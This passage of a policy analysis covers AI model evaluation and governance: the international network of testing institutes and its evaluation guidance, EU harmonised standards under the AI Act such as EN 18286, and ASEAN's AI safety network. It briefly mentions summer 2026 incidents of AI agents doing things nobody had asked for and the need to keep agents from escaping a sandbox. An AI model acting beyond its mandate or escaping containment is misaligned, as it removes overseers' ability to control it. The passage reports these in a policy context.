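Some failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode prompt told the model to use a file called encrypt.txt when the file was encrypt.py, which alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test machine apparently couldn't reach, so both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues suggest that testers consider leaving these tasks out of the analysis. If only one of two institutes did so, their scores for the same model would differ.

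The exercise was useful practice for the AI Office. Its staff now read companies' own evaluation reports, and they are more likely to ask about the test environment after seeing a typo waste four of a model's attempts. Still, the exercise covered only two open-weight models, and the Office relied on public benchmarks made by others. The version of Cybench came from CAISI, although the United States didn't take part.

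### From shared principles to guidance

After the San Diego meeting, the Network published a list of points on which its members agreed. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight, including four that few testers would object to. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

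Members and companies had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the model could cause harm, what to prioritise on a small budget, or which results to keep secret. They also had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with search and memory, rather than the model inside it.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and released its first full guidance document, *Best Practice*. The document covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers, and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

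The evaluator first defines the objective and exactly what the test should measure. Comparing two models calls for a different test from estimating how much one could help a hacker. The evaluator then looks for a benchmark that matches that definition. It should not be so easy that all the leading models score near the top, and the models should be unlikely to have seen its questions in training.

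When comparing models, the Network separates how a model produces answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but the choice of prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator should keep a prompt fixed to find out which model handles it best, but may need to adapt it to find out the most that each model can do.

Capability elicitation is the process of bringing out a model's full ability. Its main danger is that an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until the score looks good on the particular questions being tested. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets with no overlap. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes the prompt and settings on about 70% to 80% of the total, and uses the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. These figures are starting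 points, and a very large benchmark would not need so large a share for tuning.

Evaluators should keep full logs of what the model received and produced, along with the grader's record. They should also note the model version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code and all the settings. Without this information, another institute may be unable to work out why its result differs.

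#### One model, two scores

Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 100 hacking tasks, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any given attempt. Both let it try every task ten times. The first institute reports the share of attempts that succeed, which is about 20%. The second counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the second institute reports about 89%.

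Both scores are valid, but the first shows how reliable the model is, while the second is closer to what matters if an attacker can keep trying. In the July 2025 exercise, each model solved about half of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others, so the choice of score would have made a large difference there too.

Even if both institutes count the same way, they can get different scores. One might use a hosting company that has compressed the model to save memory, while the other runs the full version and lets it reason for longer. The Network advises institutes to record all these choices and check early results against the developer's published scores. This should let them find out why their scores differ, though it won't make the scores match.

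#### Gaps in the guidance

The guidance leaves out most of the tests that bear directly on safety. It doesn't cover tests of agents, tests that need expert judges, or red-team tests, in which people attack a model's safeguards. It also excludes propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

There is a practical reason to leave out agent testing, since new evaluators will probably start with automated tests and the methods for agents are less settled. But the incidents of summer 2026 involved agents doing things nobody had asked for, and capability tests are weak evidence of how a model will behave. The Network also left out the interpretation of results, even though its founders had named shared ways of interpreting tests as a priority in 2024.

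Members have separately made some progress on the open questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three papers, none of them from the AI Office: one from Singapore on testing whole systems, one from Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and one from France on what to do first when resources are short.

#### The American draft behind it

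The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests from the American standards agency. It refers readers to that draft about ten times, often for details, and takes from it the three principles for designing a test: comparability, realism and cost control. The EU's code of practice appears in one footnote, which says the code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

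NIST had already claimed in February that the Network's consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The guidance supports this claim, although an agency with orders to promote American interests has a motive to make it. The British coordinator also names the draft as the main text the Network built on. British and Singaporean work is prominent too, including the two countries' testing software, Inspect and Moonshot.

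The United States shaped the Network's first guidance, even though it had not joined the Network's largest test, because it had a detailed draft ready when the other members needed one.

### What the Network can deliver

The Network is best at work that needs several countries but no legal powers. A single institute would struggle to find fluent speakers of Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili who can also judge an AI agent's actions. Joint tests also expose mistakes that a team working alone would find hard to spot.

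The exercises mostly used models that anyone could download, and none of the reports describes testing a model before its release. Closer access has come through smaller arrangements. Hersey noted that the American and British institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model by November 2024. Members can also go further by working in pairs. In June 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) reported on how agents leak data during ordinary use. Each built its own testing set-up and ran the same 12 scenarios. The EU and Singapore have not published anything similar under their own arrangement.

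The Network also doesn't tell anyone which models to avoid. It hid the models' names in the agent exercise, which probably made it easier for members to cooperate and for companies to tolerate the results. But without the names, a hospital choosing between two agents can't do much with the finding that Model A leaks less than Model B.

The network has no binding votes, so its members publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions. This holds together a group that includes both the United States and the European Union, but it favours advice that requires little of anyone. Members and companies disagreed even on how flexible a report template should be.

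### Whether the AI Office leads

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to work out what each member did in each exercise. In the table, members that led an exercise, or part of one, also ran models for it. A member "helped design" a test if it contributed something new, such as tasks or measures. "Other work" means translation, grading or analysis.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 (agents) |
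|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Not named | Other work | Ran models |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models, helped design | Ran models, helped design |
| Britain | Led | Led | Led |
| Canada | Not named | Other work | Other work |
| France | Not named | Helped design | Ran models, helped design |
| Japan | Not named | Led | Other work |
| Kenya | Not named | Other work | Helped design |
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
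| South Korea | Not named | Other work | Ran models, helped design |
| United States | Led | Other work | Did not take part |

On this record, the AI Office takes part but does not lead. Adan and colleagues describe its position as "execution without design", meaning that it ran tests that others had designed. Kenya had the opposite role in the agent exercise, writing new tasks that Singapore ran. Singapore led every exercise although it represents about six million people and the AI Office represents some 450 million, so population size doesn't explain who leads.

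The comparison is limited because it relies on published reports, which may cover the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and it can't show whether a member wanted a larger role. The AI Office was also new, and it was preparing for the AI Act's duties for model providers, which began in August 2025, after all three exercises. But European expertise was available, and the AI Office was not the main source of it. France, which is in the EU and has its own institute, contributed a cybersecurity benchmark to the second exercise and new tasks to the third.

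Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the legal power to demand access to a model, which could change this. No other member has used such a power in the Network's joint tests. The AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict the Office from sharing what it learns, but it could propose better tests based on what it has seen.

The EU can also give the Network's work more force than the Network itself can. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, and the AI Office judges whether they comply. If the AI Office came to treat the Network's guidance as a sign of good testing, American companies could have to answer to the office for whether they follow advice that draws heavily on an American draft.

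## European AI standards and the international standards bodies

The Network's guidance on testing AI models is voluntary. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC also write voluntary standards, but EU law can give a legal benefit to those who follow them.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, and experts join through their national standards bodies. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, and observers came from Japan and Canada, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The committee's work for the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants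 or helps run a power grid, rather than the advanced models that the AI Office supervises.

### From request to citation

The Commission sent its first request, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. CEN and CENELEC were free to refuse it but accepted. In June 2025 the Commission issued a new version, M/613, to match the Act's final text. CEN and CENELEC call this an amendment, although the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repeals and replaces the earlier request. Both versions cover the same ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and procedures for checking conformity.

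Work on quality management has gone furthest. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting their products. JTC 21 drafted a standard for this, prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, shows that the drafters used "quality" in an unusual sense, to mean compliance with everything the Act requires of providers. The draft has clauses on management's responsibilities, testing, data, suppliers, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex covers how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system might affect.

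European Commission officials follow the drafting but don't write the text or vote on it. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

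The public enquiry on prEN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and closed on 22 January 2026. During a public enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without belonging to it. CEN's record shows that a formal vote closed on 11 June. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it became EN 18286:2026.

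In the last step, the Commission compares the finished text with the law and its own request. Its checklist covers, for example, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. On 14 October 2026, the Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, almost three years and five months after the first request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI.

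### What citation changes

Until October, EN 18286 was a document that companies could follow if they found it useful. Its citation that month gave it the presumption of conformity. If a provider has followed the standard and a national authority still thinks the provider's procedures fall short of the Act, the authority now has to show why. Without a standard, the provider would have to defend its own reading of Article 17.

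The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. A company that follows EN 18286 for its hiring software must still show by other means that its training data is good enough and that a person can override the software's decisions. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

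No court has ruled on whether the presumption can cover Article 17, which EN 18286 addresses. In M/613, the Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI systems themselves. In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, it treated Article 17 as something a standard could cover too, and its decision to cite EN 18286 fits that view.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says that "This standard changes everything." The standard deals with one of the Act's requirements, which does not apply until December 2027, so a company that adopts the standard now is preparing early.

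EN 18286 has some reach outside the EU. Its drafters wrote it for European providers and for foreign ones that sell, or plan to sell, in the EU. CEN and CENELEC also have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU: Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Every member must publish European standards unchanged as national ones. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists this one as EVS-EN 18286, and the British and Turkish bodies must publish it too. This spreads the text without a treaty, but not its legal effect. A British company that follows the standard gains a presumption under EU law but nothing comparable at home, unless the UK Parliament chooses to provide it.

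### Links to ISO and IEC

The international bodies, ISO and IEC, also have national members, and the same organisation often represents a country at both the European and international levels. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, either ISO or CEN can lead on a text, and both then vote on it in parallel, so that the same document can become both an international and a European standard. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 provides for parallel votes by IEC and CENELEC and has CENELEC offer its new projects to IEC first. These agreements save experts from writing the same standard twice and companies from having to meet two versions.

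SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC created in 2017, develops international AI standards. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and China is a member. JTC 21 draws a good deal on SC 42's work. At the end of 2025, an international project was leading the work on how AI systems should log events, and the two committees were jointly writing a taxonomy of AI methods. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggested that SC 42's taxonomy of what developers should disclose could be a solid foundation for European work on transparency, provided it covered risks to individuals. ISO and IEC have since published that taxonomy.

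The EU also tries to influence international standards by paying experts to take part in standards work. In its questions and answers on AI standards, the European Commission wrote that StandICT, a programme it supports, had channelled more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, partly so that international standards would reflect EU priorities. The figure does not show whether the funding changed any international standard.

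Trade law gives Europe another reason to start from ISO and IEC texts. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A code annexed to the agreement contains a similar provision for standards bodies. The EU lost a case under the agreement in 2002, when the WTO's Appellate Body, ruling on a complaint from Peru, found that the EU should have used an international food standard as the basis for its law on which fish could be sold as "sardines".

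Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, the Commission needs a good reason to depart from an international AI standard. Its standardisation request, M/613, lets JTC 21 build on ISO and IEC texts only if they are compatible with the AI Act's purpose, definitions and requirements, and with "Union values and principles". The first condition rests on a fairly ordinary argument that the international text was written for a different purpose. The second would be harder to defend before a WTO panel, because any government could cite its own values. The agreement covers goods but not services, so it is unclear how far it applies to AI that customers use over the internet.

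### Risk to a company and risk to a person

ISO and IEC had already published a standard on a subject close to that of Article 17. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses. Auditors can certify companies against it, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic both have certificates. The Commission examined whether the standard would satisfy Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because it found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of each management system.

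ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, in practice on whether an organisation will meet its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software unfairly marks down some people with disabilities. A fix would cost €200,000, and the company expects to lose €50,000 from complaints and cancelled contracts if it does nothing. If it looked only at its own finances, it might tolerate the flaw. Under the Act, it has to start from the harm to the applicants, who lose the same chance of a job whether or not they complain.

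The two approaches overlap more than this example suggests. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, and a company can make the protection of applicants one of its objectives. But the company chooses those objectives and decides how much risk to accept, which is hard to reconcile with a law that sets minimum requirements for everyone. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 also concerns how an organisation is run rather than the products that the AI Act regulates. The JRC argued that European standards needed to cover the AI system itself, from the first idea to monitoring after sale.

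If Europe had used its votes in SC 42 to improve the international standard instead of writing a rival, JTC 21 would probably have missed its deadlines by even more. Revising an international standard takes years, and members without an AI Act had little reason to change it to fit the EU's Act. A critic could still argue that Europe should have done this, because it would have spared companies a second standard.

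From November 2025 to February 2026, CEN and CENELEC consulted their members on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a voluntary European standard. A company can use it alongside EN 18286, whose draft has an annex showing which clauses of the two standards correspond. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can therefore reuse some of its procedures, but it has to meet the remaining requirements of EN 18286 before it can claim the presumption of conformity.

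### Missed deadlines

M/593 set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for the standards. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission then issued M/613, which moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away. None of the drafts had reached public enquiry by then.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. A standard could also skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well, and the committee would then deal with any comments in the next edition. The record for EN 18286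 includes a formal vote, so JTC 21 does not seem to have used that shortcut for it.

The state of the drafts that December, as ETUC described it, shows how much remained to be done:

| Area, with article of the AI Act | Draft | State in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (17) | prEN 18286 | In public enquiry |
| Risk management (9) | prEN 18228 | Review of more than 400 requests for reconsideration |
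| Datasets and bias (10) | Two separate texts | Working drafts due by early 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight (12 to 14) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry due to start in January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (15) | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry due to start in February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (15) | Working draft | Extensive rewrite after comments from the Commission |
| Conformity assessment (43) | New draft due that month | Enquiry due by February 2026 |

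There are several explanations for the delay. JRC wrote that the committee often struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what they should cover. At the Copenhagen meeting, Commission officials attributed much of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission's own demands also added work, as with the cybersecurity draft, although a text it would later have refused to cite would have been of little use. The committee was also trying to write verifiable requirements for things like human oversight, for which engineers had few settled methods.

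By early December 2026, EN 18286 appeared to be the only standard the Commission had cited under the Act, with less than a month of the target period left. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it if other standards are still unfinished.

#### The new dates for high-risk systems

The duties for standalone high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start only once standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the member states dropped that condition and made the two dates fixed start dates in the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

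The legislators cited late standards, a lack of guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities among their reasons. Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

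The legislators were right to prefer fixed dates. Many of the people who draft the standards work for companies that will have to follow the law, and those companies would benefit from slow drafting if the law could not start until the standards were ready. A fixed date removes that incentive, although there is no good evidence that anyone stalled on purpose.

Each month of postponement also lets more high-risk systems avoid the Act's duties after 2027. A system already on the market before the duties start generally does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The amending law makes clear that this applies to a whole type and model, so a company that sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

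### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 and reported that 55% of them came from companies or consultancies. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee's work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

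The Commission disputed the claim that industry dominated JTC 21. It cited a survey, launched in March 2025 by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. It also argued that a strong industry presence was reasonable because the work needs technical specialists and companies are the main users of the standards.

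Both counts could be accurate. Membership may have changed between them, survey results depend on who responds, and a freelance consultant might count as "independent" in one and as a consultant in the other. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and under the code of conduct, participants who pass on information from meetings must not reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics of its own, which leaves it poorly placed to report, as it must, on whether the process is balanced. This lack of data supports Corporate Europe Observatory's case for disclosure better than its case about dominance.

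Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, which few charities can afford. The EU tries to offset this with grants for standards work in all fields, averaging €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. Among these groups, Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC's experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But the Commission acknowledged that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of expertise in standardisation still hold such groups back.

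The October 2025 measures made this problem harder to solve. A small drafting group works faster than an open one because fewer people can object, and the people already active in the committee are likely to be those whose employers can spare them. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups could still comment and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. But commenting on a finished draft gives people less say than helping to write it, especially if the committee can defer the comments to the next edition.

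The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. Her recommendations are not binding, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations. The Commission has more influence over them because it pays for some of their work and decides whether to cite the resulting standards.

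### Who owns a standard that forms part of the law

CEN and CENELEC's members, like ISO and IEC, sell copies of standards to help pay for their work. This practice became harder to defend in 2016, when the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The case was a dispute over defective stone in an Irish building, and the Court also held that the Commission must monitor how standards bodies write harmonised standards.

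Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the two groups, finding that the public interest in people being able to read the law that governs them outweighed those commercial interests. It did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted.

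The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It told the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, agendas and minutes stay confidential. On that reading, the public gained a right of access to EN 18286 in October 2026, after the drafters had made all the important choices. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the same openness should apply while experts are still writing. The Commission has the stronger reading of what the Court decided, since the case concerned finished standards. But it does not answer the political objection that citizens can usually follow how a law is made, yet can read these standards only once they are finished.

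ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the EU's General Court in late 2024 to protect their texts from disclosure. Many European standards reproduce international ones word for word. If the Commission has to release the European versions for free, ISO and IEC could lose sales far beyond Europe, because anyone can read a document once it is online. Their financial concern is fair, since someone has to pay for meetings, editing and translation. Public funding could replace the lost sales, but a body that depends on the Commission's budget might find it harder to disagree with the Commission.

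The dispute could also affect cooperation on AI by making ISO and IEC less willing to let Europe turn their texts into harmonised standards, which would weaken the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements. JTC 21 could respond by writing more of its own standards, but that would not avoid the problem completely. It drafted EN 18286 because the international standard did not fit, yet many of the draft's definitions came from ISO and IEC documents.

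### General-purpose models

The standardisation request M/613 does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, even though the AI Act allows standards on them. A provider that followed such a standard would gain a presumption of conformity, which it cannot get by following the EU's code of practice.

The standards apply to general-purpose models only indirectly. JRC wrote that they should apply to every high-risk system, including one with a general-purpose model inside. For example, a Dublin company that builds hiring software on an American model has to test the software for accuracy, log what it does and let a recruiter overrule it. The draft of EN 18286 also includes a supply-chain clause about what the company buys from others. But the standards do not cover how the American developer should test whether its model could help with a cyberattack, or how it should keep an agent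 from escaping a sandbox. The code of practice covers those questions, and the Network's guidance deals with part of the testing.

The international committee has not filled this gap either. In late 2025 its members approved amendments that extend two of its basic standards, on AI terminology and on machine learning, to generative AI. The amendments give engineers shared terms and concepts for describing such systems but set no safety thresholds.

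A standard for advanced models would be hard to write in the usual way, because standards bodies record what experts already agree on. M/613 defines "state of the art" as accepted good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage. The code of practice uses the same phrase to mean something more demanding. If JTC 21 ever wrote a standard for these models using the Commission's definition in M/613, a company could run older tests and gain stronger legal protection than the code offers.

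## The ASEAN AI Safety Network, compared with the African Union

European AI standards get much of their force from the AI Act. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no such law and no regulator. Since 2024 its members have agreed on two guides to AI governance, a roadmap and a plan for a regional safety network, none of them legally binding. The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, was in a similar position when it endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024.

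### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN has had 11 members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Under the ASEAN Charter, a treaty in force since 2008, they decide by consultation and consensus. Officials negotiate a text until no government objects, so any member can hold out for weaker wording. If members can't agree, or if one of them seriously breaches the Charter, the matter goes to the leaders' summit, which normally works by consensus too. The Charter also commits members not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. The ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta cannot investigate a company or fine a government.

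ASEAN members sign treaties with each other, mostly on trade, so Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (October 2023) goes too far in describing all ASEAN policies as voluntary. On 14 November 2026, their ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which should enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, called the agreement legally binding and said it included cooperation on AI. A promise to cooperate is hard to break, so the agreement probably adds little force to the AI guides. But it shows that the guides are voluntary because members chose not to make them binding.

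### Two guides and a roadmap

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* is for companies and public bodies that build or use AI. Adoption is voluntary, and the Guide does not replace any existing or future law (ASEAN, 2024). It sets out seven principles, including fairness, safety and accountability, and encourages national authorities to refer to them when they make policy.

Its most practical recommendation is that an organisation assess the risk of a system, using a template in an annex, and then choose how closely people should supervise it. With a human "in the loop", the system advises and a person decides. With a human "over the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can take over. With a human "out of the loop", it acts alone. A hospital would normally want a doctor to make the final diagnosis, while an online shop can let software recommend shoes without anyone checking.

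The Guide covers only "traditional" AI in commercial, non-military uses. Although it came out more than a year after ChatGPT, for generative AI it only lists risks, such as deepfakes and false answers, and recommends that members adapt the text later. ASEAN's digital ministers did so fairly quickly, approving an expanded guide on generative AI in January 2025, according to Kao (2025), in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*.

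For incident reporting, the expanded guide recommends that developers have a process for finding out about failures after release, fixing them and notifying the people affected. The EU's code of practice asks for something similar but sets deadlines and has companies report to the AI Office. ASEAN has no regional authority to receive such reports, so a company that follows the guide has to work out whom to tell in each country.

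Ministers approved the third text, the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap*, at the same time. It runs to 2030 and is for governments rather than companies. It sets tasks for each country according to how ready it is for AI. An "emerging" country should begin by writing a national AI strategy and naming a body to coordinate it. A "promising" one should set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new AI products under a regulator's supervision. An "advanced" one should review its existing AI rules and strengthen its cybersecurity.

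In its roadmap, ASEAN (2025) attributes the failure of such plans to AI agencies with unclear mandates, overlapping or contradictory programmes, and governments that give responsible AI a lower priority than projects that attract venture capital. The roadmap's own priorities lean somewhat the same way. Of the eight actions it singles out for the region, one is to support start-ups and another is to expand digital infrastructure, but none is to test advanced models or share incident reports. The United States paid for the roadmap through USAID, an aid agency that has since closed.

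### The declaration of October 2025

ASEAN's leaders adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI Safe, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. In it, they reaffirmed a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had proposed the network and led a feasibility study and consultations with the other members.

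CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and non-binding. Its functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together, and help members develop national and regional safeguards. It also supports ASEAN's working group on AI governance and the senior officials who prepare the digital ministers' meetings. The declaration gives it no power to demand information from developers.

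The ASEAN network shares little with the international Network of testing institutes except its name. ASEAN's leaders were responding to a broader set of problems, including misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and the gap in technical skills between members. Singapore has led the international group's joint tests and could supply much of the expertise if ASEAN wanted to run its own tests.

*ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (US-ASEAN Business Council, 2025) gives the best account of the network's structure. A governing council of senior officials from the member states would set the direction, and a dedicated secretariat in Malaysia would run the network day to day. The declaration left funding to be decided later. Ministers were to work out a sustainable funding model, and Malaysia was asked to bring them a formal proposal.

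MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a press release from a Malaysian government agency, mentions ASEAN's dialogue partners (a group that includes the United States, China, Japan and the EU), international organisations, companies and universities as possible partners. The declaration also names civil society as a partner, though it doesn't give campaign groups a seat on the governing council. CADE considers the inclusion of civil society important because it gives these groups a recognised place in the network's work.

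One of the network's aims is to give members a "better voice on the global stage", according to Adrian Marcellus, who heads MyDIGITAL (Gonzalez, *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*). This diplomatic aim is sensible for a region where only Singapore has a seat in the international Network, though 11 governments would have to agree on a shared position.

### What exists by late 2026

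Officials at first expected the network to start work early in 2026, as The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* reported. The date then slipped:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Digital ministers endorse the project in Bangkok |
| August 2025 | Officials expect a first rollout by early 2026 |
| October 2025 | Leaders adopt the declaration in Kuala Lumpur |
| December 2025 | Plans still have the headquarters opening in early 2026 |
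| January 2026 | Digital ministers endorse the declaration in Hanoi |
| July 2026 | Kao says the network "will be formally established within this year" |

The January 2026 endorsement may have achieved less than it seemed to. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the ministers had endorsed the declaration, which their leaders had adopted three months earlier, and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. He did not mention a budget or a funding model. Six months later, Kao still described the network's formal establishment as yet to happen. By early December, the network did not appear to have published a budget, a work programme or research, and ASEAN did not appear to have announced that the network was open.

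One likely reason is that ASEAN's chair changes every year. Malaysia made the network a priority during its year, but the Philippines took over in 2026 and concentrated on helping small businesses use AI. Singapore is next and plans to promote AI adoption and the flow of data across borders, as Baharudin (2026) reported in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*. Neither country has opposed the network, but a new body without its own money depends on someone continuing to push for it.

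ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) had warned that a network of governments, companies and civil society groups would face conflicting interests and long deliberations. The think tank suggested starting with definitions, guidelines and risk assessment, moving on to training and pilot projects, and only then building the permanent network. ASEAN's leaders instead announced the permanent network first. ISIS Malaysia also cited ASEAN's human rights commission as a partly successful model for combining official and civil society views, but the commission is a modest precedent because it cannot compel governments to act.

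Other governments have acted without waiting for the secretariat. At the ASEAN summit in Manila in November 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a digital package with ASEAN that included developing AI safety standards. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) noted that he gave few details of how Australia would fund or implement it. His government has also promised a bill for early 2027 that would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models. If it passes, Southeast Asian officials will be able to study a binding law from a nearby country as well as the EU's.

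The next day Japan and ASEAN launched a partnership on AI safety and security, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). A separate ASEAN-Japan statement from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications commits both sides to AI with "meaningful human oversight" throughout a system's life. At the same summit, Malaysia asked for closer work with China on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). ASEAN can probably get training and technical help from all three countries. Combining their advice into one regional approach will be harder if they disagree, and harder still if ASEAN has no staff assigned to do it.

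### The EU's 2023 campaign in Asia

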